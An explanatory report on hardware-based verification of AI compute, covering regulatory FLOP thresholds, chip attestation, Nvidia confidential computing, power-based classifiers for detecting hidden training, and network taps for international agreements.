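# Hardware mechanisms for verifying AI compute, and how verification differs from enforcement

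## What does it mean to verify the use of AI chips?

Verifying the use of AI chips means checking a claim about what those chips have computed, using evidence beyond their owner's word. Interest in verification comes mainly from the decision by governments and drafters of international agreements to regulate the amount of computation ("compute") that goes into an AI model. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and it requires physical machinery that an outsider can find, count and, if necessary, withhold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and its developer must then assess and mitigate risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training above 10^26 operations, until the order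 was revoked in January 2025.

Under both rules, the developer supplies the figure. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a developer in Europe has two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model reaches the threshold or the developer expects it to, and the notice must include a compute estimate and the method behind it. The guidelines, which the European Commission (2025) issued that July, allow hardware-based and architecture-based estimates. A hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. An architecture-based estimate for the usual design of language model is roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per unit of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion units of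 text would take just over 10^25 operations. Both calculations are easy, but the inputs are internal to the company, and a regulator who has only the company's figures cannot tell whether the result is right.

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey from the University of Chester, found that the EU, US and UK arrangements all relied on self-reported figures. None had an independent technical way to check whether a reported total was accurate, whether developers had disclosed every relevant run, or whether anyone had split up the work to stay under the threshold. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from June 2025, also says that self-reporting cannot replace external verification.

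How much verification matters depends on who the parties are. A domestic regulator can demand documents and fine a company that lies, and much ordinary regulation relies on self-reports backed by such powers. Rival states don't have these powers over each other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, propose an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. Verification is a key part of their proposal because the parties would not trust one another. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes their letter and recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China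 to prepare verification measures.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, even on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could verify many possible agreements without speculative advances in technology. Existing hardware would be enough for some of these agreements, while others would need heavy investment in new verification equipment.

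### Chips, runs and parties

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. The usual example in this literature is the H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) from the American company Nvidia. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts high-end data-centre AI chips at under 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023. This is one reason to think that rules aimed at them could leave most computing unaffected. Developers connect many AI chips with fast network links to form a cluster, so that the chips can share one job. Clusters for the most capable models can exceed 100,000 H100s.

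Training produces a model. The chips process a large body of data and adjust the model's parameters, or weights, a little at each step. A training run is one such job from start to finish. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write code.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations, which is easy to confuse with speed, the number performed per second. The US order used both. It set reporting thresholds of 10^26 total operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster with networking above 100 gigabits per second. A cluster running constantly at 10^20 operations per second would reach Europe's threshold of 10^25 total operations in 100,000 seconds, a little over a day. Real clusters run well below their peak speed. For example, 10,000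 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second (about the level of an H100), would take about 29 days if they ran at 40 per cent of that peak.

Firmware is the low-level code that runs a device's components. The manufacturer normally signs it so the device can reject a version someone else has altered. Some verification proposals need only a firmware update, not new chips. O'Gara and colleagues count a mechanism as "hardware-enabled" if it relies on functions embedded in the hardware, even if the only change is a firmware or driver update. They include network cards and switches as well as AI chips.

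The party making a claim about its chips is the prover, and the party that wants evidence for the claim is the verifier. They might be a developer and a regulator, or two states, which would probably each play both roles. The claim could be about how much compute was used, where the chips are, which data went into a model, or whether the developer ran an agreed safety test. Claims about what did not happen are harder to support. For example, "we have trained no model above 10^25 FLOP" requires evidence about every chip the prover has, whereas "this model took less than 10^25 FLOP" requires the records of one run.

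### Observation, attestation and enforcement

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that a training run used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the 10^25 threshold.

Observation means collecting signals about what the chips are doing. Here, a meter on or beside each chip counts operations as they happen. Parts of such a meter already exist in the H100, which has internal counters for operations, memory accesses and power, among other things. Ansari considers these counters the weakest basis for metering against a hostile owner, because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware interfaces give access to them. A much cruder instrument is an electricity meter for a whole building. With any instrument, if the readings pass through the developer's hands on their way to the regulator, the regulator is still largely relying on the developer's word.

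Attestation deals with that difficulty. The device digitally signs its total with a secret key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the total came from that device and hasn't been changed since. A large run involves thousands of devices, so someone has to combine their totals. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a small auditable "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip that would do this with signed receipts. If devices A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z operations to a result, the processors could merge their receipts into one for X + Y + Z, then reduce it to a statement that the total is below some limit L. The regulator would learn that the run stayed under 10^25 operations without needing to learn by how much or anything about the model.

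A figure with a valid signature can still be false. A device whose meter undercounts will sign the undercount, and a thief who has extracted the key can sign any figure. The total also covers only the chips that took part in the signing.

Verification means deciding whether to believe a developer's account of its chip use, with observation and attestation as evidence. Before deciding, the regulator checks the signatures, considers whether the meter can be trusted, compares the meter's count with the electricity bill and an inspector's tally of chips, and looks for other chips that could have done part of the work. No single component does all of this, and some of the evidence may come from people and documents.

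Enforcement means preventing or limiting a use of the chips. In the example, a rule in the guarantee processor's firmware would stop the run when the count reached 10^25. With verification alone, the device would only sign that same count, so the developer could continue past 10^25, but the regulator would find out. Enforcement does not require a fixed limit on the chip. An authority can refuse to renew a permission that the chip needs in order to run, and a cloud company can close a customer's account. Enforcement here does not include fines and sanctions after a breach, which are responses to what verification has found.

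Each of these layers can exist without the next. A grid operator's readings are observation without attestation, and a chip can sign totals for years without a rule that blocks anything. A chip could also enforce a limit without reporting anything. Outsiders would then know nothing about the owner's work, but they would still need some reason to believe that the rule was in place and working.

An accurate, signed FLOP total can still understate what a model can do. *Beyond Training* (2026), Ansari's companion paper to the survey, points out that the EU, US and UK thresholds attach no obligation to inference, although a developer can raise a model's performance by using more compute there, for example by sampling many answers to the same question. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might need only 10^24 in another that relies more on inference. Those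 figures are illustrative, not measured, but the weakness in the thresholds is real. Distributed training raises a different problem. Rahman argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) that newer algorithms could let developers carry out frontier-scale training on scattered hardware, without the large data centres that most proposals assume a monitor could detect. This is a problem with the inventory of chips, since a verifier cannot use a meter on a machine it does not know about.

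### Where different authors draw the lines

There is no settled vocabulary. Ansari's survey of hardware mechanisms sorts 20 of them into seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement, and grades each on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative. In this scheme, monitoring detects what someone is using compute for, and includes cloud billing records, power readings, on-chip metering and location tracking. Verification confirms that claims are true, using methods such as physical inspection and trusted execution environments. These environments are protected areas of a processor that shield code and data from the machine's operator and can attest to what is running. Enforcement constrains or penalises, and ranges from export controls to off-switches inside the chip.

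The scheme's categories overlap. The verification category includes a chip that slows down or halts when an authority fails to renew its certificate, and the enforcement category includes similar designs. The entry on metering, under monitoring, includes a design that halts execution at a FLOP cap. This overlap is hard to avoid when sorting devices, because one device can count operations, sign the count and act on it.

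Petrie and colleagues, who call their design FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), classify mechanisms by how they affect the chip owner's options. They use "verification" for mechanisms that let a chip's user make claims another party can check. They distinguish it from several kinds of rule, including commitments that owners take on voluntarily and powers that leave the decision to an authority. O'Gara and colleagues make a similar distinction between mechanisms that give outsiders visibility and mechanisms that enable enforcement. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper by Chinese and Western researchers, divides verification itself into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. The UN board defines verification as one party's ability to "attest" to the actions of another, using that word more broadly, for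 verification as a whole.

This report follows FlexHEG in distinguishing verification, which shows what a chip did, from enforcement, which prevents it from doing something. It divides verification into observation and attestation because a faulty meter, which corrupts observation, needs a different remedy from a stolen key, which compromises attestation. Attestation is used in the narrow engineering sense of a statement signed by a device. A licence that can halt a chip counts as enforcement here, although Ansari lists it under verification.

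### A short history

This line of work starts with Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which examined how states could verify each other's compliance with rules on large training runs. Shavit proposed that firmware on the chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights for inspectors to compare with the developer's training records, while authorities tracked the supply of chips. Two reports in January 2024 brought the idea into the American debate about export controls. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, presented "verification" and "operating licenses" as separate functions, with the licences as the means of enforcement. It noted that commercial chips already had much of the necessary machinery, and estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden it against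 determined attackers. A working paper by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, included a scheme in which a GPU would drop to 1 per cent of its performance if its licence expired.

FlexHEG initially focused on enforcement. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an August memo, proposed chips that would check their own compliance with multilaterally agreed rules and that nobody could bypass without ruining the chip. It expected this to remove the need for chip registries and human inspections, and projected that prototypes could be demonstrated by the end of 2025. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) published an interim report the same month, in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a three-part series that appeared in 2025. The first part, in April, judged key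 aspects of the original vision technically and politically infeasible, at least for early versions. It treated rules on the device as one configuration among several, with verification alone as a major alternative. The third part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), therefore discusses verification-based and ruleset-based international agreements separately. A year after the first part appeared, Ansari still graded FlexHEG verification as requiring research and development, meaning that it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype.

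## What can be observed about the work a chip is doing?

A working chip draws current, fills its memory and exchanges data with other chips. If a cloud company owns the chip, it also bills a customer for the chip's time. Each of these activities leaves a trace that an outsider could collect. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second part of the FlexHEG series, lists five sources of data at the accelerator: memory, instructions, network traffic, performance counters and power. Billing records and a building's electricity meter give less direct evidence of what a chip is computing, but they already exist.

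| Signal | What it reveals | Who must install or permit it | How far it depends on the prover's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Which customer used how many chips, of what type, for how long | The cloud provider, which already keeps them | Little if the provider is independent; almost entirely if the developer owns the data centre |
| Facility power | Whether a site carries a large, steady load | The grid operator or site owner; infrared imaging from outside needs no permission | Little for the total, but the owner supplies the explanation of what the load was |
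| Chip power | The rhythm of the work, which can separate training from inference | The owner, for built-in sensors; a verifier with physical access, for an external probe | Heavily for built-in sensors; much less for the verifier's own probe |
| Performance counters | Operation counts, memory use, traffic on the chip's links | The owner, and the manufacturer if the firmware has to change | Heavily on current chips, because the owner's software reports the readings |
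| Instructions sent to the chip | The type of calculation requested | The owner, through software, firmware or an added processor | Heavily, unless the recorder is outside the owner's control |
| Memory contents | Model weights and other working data at one moment | The owner, and often the manufacturer | Partly: a sophisticated owner could falsify the data on its way out |
| Network traffic | Data entering and leaving a chip, server or cluster | The verifier, with the owner's consent to install taps | Little for the tapped cables, provided there is no other way out |

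Cloud records are the easiest to obtain, since providers already track chip types, chip-hours and network set-up. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of cloud companies as intermediaries for regulators, rates this kind of record keeping as highly feasible. Chip-hours also show the most compute a customer could have used. A customer who rents 1,000 chips for a day, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, cannot perform more than about 8.6 × 10^22 operations, which is less than a hundredth of Europe's 10^25 threshold. But as Ansari notes, one provider's records don't cover chips the customer rents from other providers or owns. A developer with its own data centre also keeps its own records, so these are another form of self-report.

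Measuring a facility's power use covers everything on the site but does little to distinguish one kind of computing from another. Ansari's example is BLOOM, an open language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, equivalent to a steady 150 kilowatts. A meter would register that load, but it would register a climate simulation in much the same way. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms.

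Instructions and memory contents reveal far more. An accelerator receives its work as small programs called kernels, and a log of them would show what kind of calculation the host computer requested. Petrie and Aarne note that the log is useful only if the verifier trusts the chip to execute what it receives. Reading the memory directly avoids that assumption, and a snapshot could support a claim about a model's architecture. Nvidia already lets third-party devices read an accelerator's memory, potentially from an ordinary expansion slot, but the data passes through several other components where a sophisticated owner might be able to spoof it. Memory also holds the model's weights, which a developer would be especially reluctant to expose.

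Performance counters show how hard the parts of a chip are working without exposing code or data. Basic readings such as temperature and memory use add almost no overhead, but detailed profiling can slow the work being monitored. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a monitoring proposal whose profiler adds between 1,200 and 5,300 per cent to the running time. The bigger problem is that the readings can be falsified. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that anyone with privileged control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log.

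### Telling training from other work

Many proposed rules restrict training but not inference, so a verifier would want to know which one a chip is doing. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures, using data from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing cluster. Ansari cites *Governing Through the Cloud* for the figure, but it originally comes from an experiment with a different purpose.

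*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) published data from 3,430 hand-labelled jobs, which ran ten types of neural network, in 26 variants, on a cluster of Nvidia V100 GPUs. The data record each GPU's processor and memory utilisation, free and used memory, two temperatures, and power draw. The paper's best classifier identified the variant correctly 93 per cent of the time from about a minute of readings. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) used the whole recording instead. It divided each recording into 100 or 1,000 windows, took the average or the spread of the readings in each window, and reached just over 95 per cent accuracy.

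Every job in the labelled data was a deep-learning job, and Tang and colleagues describe them as training jobs. The classifiers therefore only had to distinguish one network from another, not AI from a weather model or training from inference. The research was meant to help operators run clusters efficiently, so nobody tried to disguise the workloads. Weiss and colleagues also appear to have divided their data by GPU recording rather than by job. Recordings of the same job on two GPUs could therefore have ended up in both the training set and the test set, which may have made the test easier. The result is good evidence that cheap sensors capture a lot of information about a workload, but it only weakly supports the idea that a regulator could use them to catch hidden training.

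In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected that chip activity would be difficult to classify from signals such as power if a state was trying to hide it. They thought temporary access to the operator's code might help by giving the verifier correctly labelled examples from the same machines. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion, but two studies have done so since.

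Rahman and Tajdari used nine built-in readings, taken once a second, from about 1,400 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Over five rounds, they then devised 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier in response. The classifier was still right 95.2 per cent of the time on average against disguises from outside its training data, as long as the evader did not know how it worked. When the evader could study the classifier's internals, detection of unfamiliar disguises fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. Disguised jobs spread over several GPUs were easier to catch, at 99.6 per cent or better. That is encouraging, because all frontier training uses many GPUs, but the largest machine in the study had only eight.

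The classifier also mistook about 3 per cent of other work for training. If a verifier took one reading from each of 10,000 chips that were not training, it would wrongly flag around 300 of them. Repeated readings would presumably help. The verifier could also set a stricter threshold, but it would then miss more real training. Either way, a single positive result would not be enough to accuse anyone of breaking an agreement.

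Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics gives the verifier an advantage. Training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it, so training must use more energy for the same text. This seems right, but the advantage is limited because a power reading does not show how much text the chip processed, and an operator can slow training until its power draw resembles that of another job. The energy difference is more useful when the verifier has an independent count of the text processed.

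The other study avoids the owner's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled it 10 million times a second. From five seconds of signal, their classifier sorted work into training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy, including on AI models absent from its training data. The clearest sign of training was a dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights, probably because memory speed limits that step and leaves the arithmetic units mostly idle.

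Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. For each disguise, they trained a classifier on the other three and tested whether it could detect the fourth. It detected at least 99 per cent of the disguised training in three of the four cases. In the remaining case it detected between 48 and 88 per cent, until they added a rule that checked for the dip, which raised detection to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so an evader would need roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours for the same run. That might be tolerable for a small experiment, but a frontier run could require tens of thousands of extra chips.

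These numbers come from a single card, and the largest model had 21 billion parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp also made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete weight update. In a larger run with longer steps, a five-second recording could miss the update. The probe requires physical access to the hardware, and probably a continuous presence on site. Its advantage is that an evader has to change the work itself to fool it, whereas an owner who controls the built-in readings can falsify them without changing the work.

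### Copying the traffic at a cluster's edge

A classifier gives a label such as "training", but it does not identify the model or what the model did. Network traffic can reveal more because it includes users' questions and the answers they receive. But this traffic is confidential, so a verifier cannot simply ask for a copy.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a way around this. Judging by the papers it cites, the draft dates from around the middle of 2026. It describes a system for rival states that could be added to existing data centres without new AI chips. The system would put a perimeter around a group of AI servers and allow traffic to cross it only on monitored cables. At the perimeter, passive optical splitters would copy the light in the cables. The simplest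 kind of splitter is two glass fibres fused together, with no electronics in which to hide anything.

The copied traffic goes to a network tap, a device whose logic nobody can change. The tap converts the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short string of digits calculated from a record, and any change to the record produces a different hash. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash alone. Sending a hash, which cryptographers call a commitment, therefore commits the prover to a record without revealing it. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the prover keeps the plaintext, which is the readable traffic.

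Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request reaches the data centre encrypted, and a gateway decrypts it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed design for the boundary equipment, describes a device that would sit just after this gateway. A dishonest operator could smuggle data out through the timing of network packets, or through header fields whose values the sender can choose freely. To prevent this, a component of the device called an active warden first overwrites these fields with random values and evens out the timing. The request then continues to the servers, and the model's answer returns by the same route, a word or part of a word at a time.

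The tap receives a stream of bytes in which the contract is mixed with other customers' traffic, file transfers and administrators' sessions. It hashes the stream in groups of packets, without identifying requests or answers. The hashes leave on another optical fibre, which also has a splitter, so the prover can recalculate them from its own copy of the traffic and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. Both parties record when each hash arrives, because a timestamp added by the tap could carry a hidden message in its last digits. The prover stores the plaintext and writes a manifest listing what it claims each stretch of hashes represents. The verifier can later pick hashes at random and require the prover to produce the matching plaintext for checking inside a sealed facility.

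Under Cankaya's design, neither state has to trust a chip that the other has made, but the design does require guards, cameras and inspections to make sure that no cable bypasses the tap. A tap at the boundary makes it difficult to get the results of a secret job out, but Cankaya and colleagues say it does not directly stop anyone from running the job inside the boundary.

How much that helps depends on the size of the result. Cankaya thinks defenders could keep leaks through radio, sound and power lines below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, the weights of a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take about 50 years to leak, while a page of text would take less than half a minute. The tap therefore protects much better against a stolen or secretly trained model than against a few secret answers from an approved one.

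### Why training is harder to tap

For inference, the perimeter can be small. A few hundred accelerators can hold a large model and exchange all intermediate results among themselves, so mostly text and routine files cross the boundary. Text amounts to little data, even with a generous allowance for overhead. Cankaya and colleagues estimate about 200 bytes of overhead for each token (a piece of a word) in a streamed answer, so a 1,000-token answer comes to roughly 200 kilobytes.

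Training has no such natural boundary, because chips across the whole cluster must repeatedly combine their gradients, the calculated adjustments to the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, that is about 200 gigabytes at every step, or a million times the size of the answer above. A verifier would have to either tap the fast internal network or enlarge the perimeter to contain the entire training cluster, in which case the taps would not capture the gradients.

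*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimates that internal taps, placed on individual chips or on servers, would each face data rates of about 100 gigabytes to 1 terabyte per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. The taps would therefore have to record random samples or process the data as it passed. Cleaning the packets would also be harder, since any delay on these links slows training. The captured data would be arrays of numbers that mean little without a record of the model and text that produced them.

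A verifier can also use the bandwidth gap. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast links to each other and only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection would carry text for inference but not the gradients of a large distributed training run. This limits what the chips can do, so it is closer to enforcement than to observation, but it means the verifier doesn't have to classify the work.

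### Asking the memory a timed question

A tap records what passes through a cable, but not what is already inside the machine. Cankaya suggests memory challenges as an optional second source of evidence. The verifier asks a machine for a randomly chosen piece of the data the prover says is in its memory, and times the reply. A correct answer shows the prover has the data, and a fast one suggests the data is in that machine. Ordinary working memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds.

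A similar test can show that a machine has little room for anything else. The verifier fills the memory with random data, which the prover cannot compress, and then asks for pieces of it. If the machine answers every challenge correctly and on time, little space is left for a hidden model. Filling the memory also erases whatever was there before. Cankaya estimates that the procedure would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their solid-state drives, so a verifier could not run it constantly without interrupting normal work.

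Timed problems can also test whether a chip is busy. In one method Monfared and colleagues studied, a challenger sends the GPU large random matrices to multiply. The challenger can check the result with little computation and knows how long an idle chip of that type should need. If the answers are slow on average, something else may be using the chip, or the prover may have passed the problem to a different machine. The method needs no trusted counter, even if the owner has altered both the host computer and the GPU. But it uses power and computing time, and it cannot identify the competing work. Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as rough indicators, not proofs.

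### What exists so far

Many of the parts for network taps are commercial products. Cankaya's examples include Deutsche Börse, which used 60 devices to copy, timestamp and store network traffic at the Frankfurt stock exchange. Researchers at Rice University have built an active warden from a programmable network switch. The combination needed for AI verification is less advanced. Nobody has yet built an active warden in fixed hardware logic, and the boundary device that Cankaya and colleagues describe is still a design. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

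Amodo Design, an engineering company, is testing whether passive splitters work on the internal network at the signalling speeds of AI clusters, and has run early experiments on memory wiping. If servers remained connected during a memory challenge, the challenge would need to tell one server's memory from another's. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing probe on the network can do this. On the chip side, Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements, but it is far from a complete guarantee processor.

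### Tying a signal to a device and a job

Even an accurate reading is of little use if it comes from the wrong chip. An owner could record the built-in readings of a permitted job and play them back while the chip trains something else, and a better classifier would not detect this. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the verifier can read the counters by a route the owner cannot alter, the hardware signs the readings in a way that prevents replay, and the monitoring program is genuine. An external probe avoids the owner's software, but someone still has to check that it stays on the right cable and that nobody has replaced it.

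The signal must also be traceable to a particular job. Ten thousand chips that all show signs of training could be training one model above a legal threshold or fifty models each below it. Cankaya argues that totals, such as training FLOP or the split between training and inference, reveal little about compliance with a rule that only approved models may run. The draft therefore calls for evidence on each job. Hashes supply part of this evidence by preventing the prover from changing its records afterwards, but they do not show that the prover described those records accurately.

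The design by Cankaya and colleagues does not cover undeclared chips, which are a separate problem. For chips it knows about, a verifier can link readings to a device either by having people guard the equipment and inspect the wiring or by attestation, in which the device signs each reading.

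## How can a chip prove what it is and what it ran?

A verifier can trust a chip's signature only if the chip has a secret key that its owner can't copy, and if there is reason to believe that the right software is using that key. The key and the component that holds it are called the root of trust, because every later check depends on them. Nvidia already builds one into its data-centre GPUs, mainly for cloud customers who want to keep their data from the cloud provider. Verifying AI compute with the same mechanism is harder, because the suspect may be the chip's owner, who has physical possession of it.

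### From a secret key to a checked report

Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each GPU at the factory. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, no software, firmware or host computer ever has access to this key. A certificate from Nvidia links the matching public key to that GPU.

When the GPU starts, a procedure called secure boot runs the firmware only if it carries Nvidia's signature. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the hardware then prevents any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset. A signature check alone would still let an owner install an old signed version with a known flaw. Petrie and Aarne describe the usual remedy, rollback protection, in which the device keeps a version number in secure memory and rejects older firmware.

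The GPU also measures its software, meaning it calculates a hash of it. Secure boot blocks unsigned firmware, and the measurement gives an outsider evidence of which signed version is running.

To get that evidence, the verifier sends the GPU a nonce, a random number it has not used before. The GPU combines the nonce with its measurements and signs the result. Without the nonce, an owner could save a good report, change the software, and then send the old report again.

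The verifier then checks that the signature matches the GPU's certificate, that the certificate leads back to Nvidia, and that Nvidia has not revoked it. Finally, it compares the measurements with the values that authentic software should produce, which Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* calls "golden" measurements. Nvidia signs and publishes these values and runs an online service that does the comparison, but customers can also do it on their own machines.

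### What a valid report proves

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists every field in the result. The current version includes the GPU's model and unique identifier, its firmware and driver versions, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. It also shows whether the nonce matched, the signature was valid and the measurements agreed with the reference values. If every check succeeds, the verifier can conclude that a genuine Nvidia GPU with that identity was running those versions of Nvidia's software when it answered the challenge.

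The report has no field for the workload or the number of operations. A regulator that receives valid reports from 10,000 GPUs knows that 10,000 genuine chips were switched on with unmodified firmware, but the reports would look the same whether the chips were training a model, answering customers' questions or sitting idle.

The attestation result also applies only to the moment it was produced. Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at startup, so a three-month training run might have a single report from its first minute. The firmware cannot change without a reset, but the verifier would need to issue further challenges to know whether a reset had taken place.

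A match with the reference values shows that the software is what Nvidia published, but that software could still have flaws or hidden functions. Nvidia signs the firmware, certifies the keys and supplies the reference values, so a verifier who distrusts Nvidia gains little from these checks. Using another company's attestation service doesn't remove this dependence. Intel's service checks the evidence from Intel processors but forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia. Nvidia also collects IP addresses and unique device IDs from users of its online service, which a rival state would probably not accept. Checking offline would avoid this disclosure, but the verifier would still rely on Nvidia's signatures.

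This matters less to an American regulator than to the parties to a US-China treaty, each of which may have to judge chips designed in the other country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests revoking the manufacturer's authority to approve firmware and giving it to a verifier both sides accept. The two sides could also produce the reference measurements together by emulating a compliant startup process on a system that keeps the prover's code private. They would still have to check the hardware itself for backdoors, which the paper treats as a separate and difficult problem.

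### Nvidia's confidential computing, from one GPU to a rack

A trusted execution environment (TEE) extends these checks from the firmware to the job being run. Nvidia calls its version confidential computing and introduced it with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Early access began in July 2023 and general access in February 2024.

The GPU works with an AMD or Intel processor in the same server, which creates a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the server's operator cannot read. The GPU cannot read that memory directly either, so the processor puts encrypted data in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the data into its own protected memory and decrypts it there. The processor attests to the virtual machine and the GPU attests to its own firmware, so a verifier needs both reports.

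Much of the policy literature describes an early version of this system. O'Gara and colleagues wrote that the H100 had encryption hardware for confidential computing on a single GPU, and that extending this to several GPUs would probably require the same hardware on NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne noted that Nvidia's system did not yet extend beyond one server. According to Nvidia's documents, coverage has since grown considerably.

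| System | GPUs in one protected environment | Traffic between processor and GPU | Traffic between GPUs over NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single-GPU mode | 1 | Encrypted | Does not arise |
| Hopper, "Protected PCIe" mode | 8 | Encrypted | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (HGX B200 and B300 servers) | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 (a full rack) | Encrypted | Encrypted |

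Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, closed the gap that O'Gara and colleagues had identified, but only within a server of up to eight GPUs. Nvidia also sold Blackwell in racks of 72 GPUs with Nvidia's Grace processor, which does not support confidential computing. Nvidia describes the Vera Rubin rack, part of its newer Rubin platform, as a single trusted environment covering processors, GPUs and the links between them. It also says customers can check the running workload, as well as the firmware and drivers, against reference measurements. The rack is now in full production.

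A rack is still small compared with a frontier training run. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 racks, and a verifier would have to establish that all the reports came from machines working together on the declared job. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, described a version of this problem in the summary of a June conference talk. They said the industry still had to work out how to bind separate components into one trusted system, so that nobody could substitute a component or relay another machine's answers.

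Confidential computing slows inference modestly. When Nvidia ran a 397-billion-parameter language model on a B300 server, turning the feature on reduced throughput by between 1 and 7.5 per cent, depending on the load. The result might be different for training, which moves more data between GPUs.

Confidential computing has two limitations that matter for verification. First, Nvidia's version is not designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Second, commercial TEEs in general have had serious vulnerabilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Intel's count of 55 found in 2024 across its own and AMD's TEEs.

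The other is that confidential mode blocks some of the observations discussed in the previous section. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that it disables the GPU's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer is doing. Petrie and Aarne add that it prevents third-party devices from reading the GPU's memory. Nvidia designed the mode to keep outsiders from learning about the workload, and a verifier is an outsider. Nvidia would probably have to make changes for a verifier to get signed evidence about the software and independent readings of the hardware at the same time.

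### Why a TEE can record a job but not rule out others

EQTY Lab and Mithril Security are working on records of how a developer trained a model. As Petrie and Aarne describe the approach, keys in the processor and GPU sign both a record of the software present at the start and a temporary session key. The session key then signs any code or data that arrives later. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures, and a match is good evidence that the logged code ran on the logged data in that environment.

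The simplest form of the method requires the developer to show the auditor everything. A program inside the protected environment could check the job in the auditor's place. If the job passed, the session key would sign a short certificate of the result, and the code and data would stay private.

Signed records can miss prohibited work because the developer chooses when to use the protected environment. Suppose a developer with 10,000 GPUs runs an approved job in confidential mode on Monday and collects a signed record. On Tuesday it restarts the same GPUs in ordinary mode and trains a prohibited model. Monday's record is still accurate, but it doesn't cover Tuesday's training.

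Secure boot does not prevent this, because it only restricts which firmware the GPU can load, and Nvidia's standard firmware will run almost any program the owner gives it. The TEE protects its own contents but does not control what the machine runs the rest of the time. Preventing Tuesday's job would require either firmware that refuses to run it or a separate component that can block it. Detecting the job would require evidence that covers all of the chips' time.

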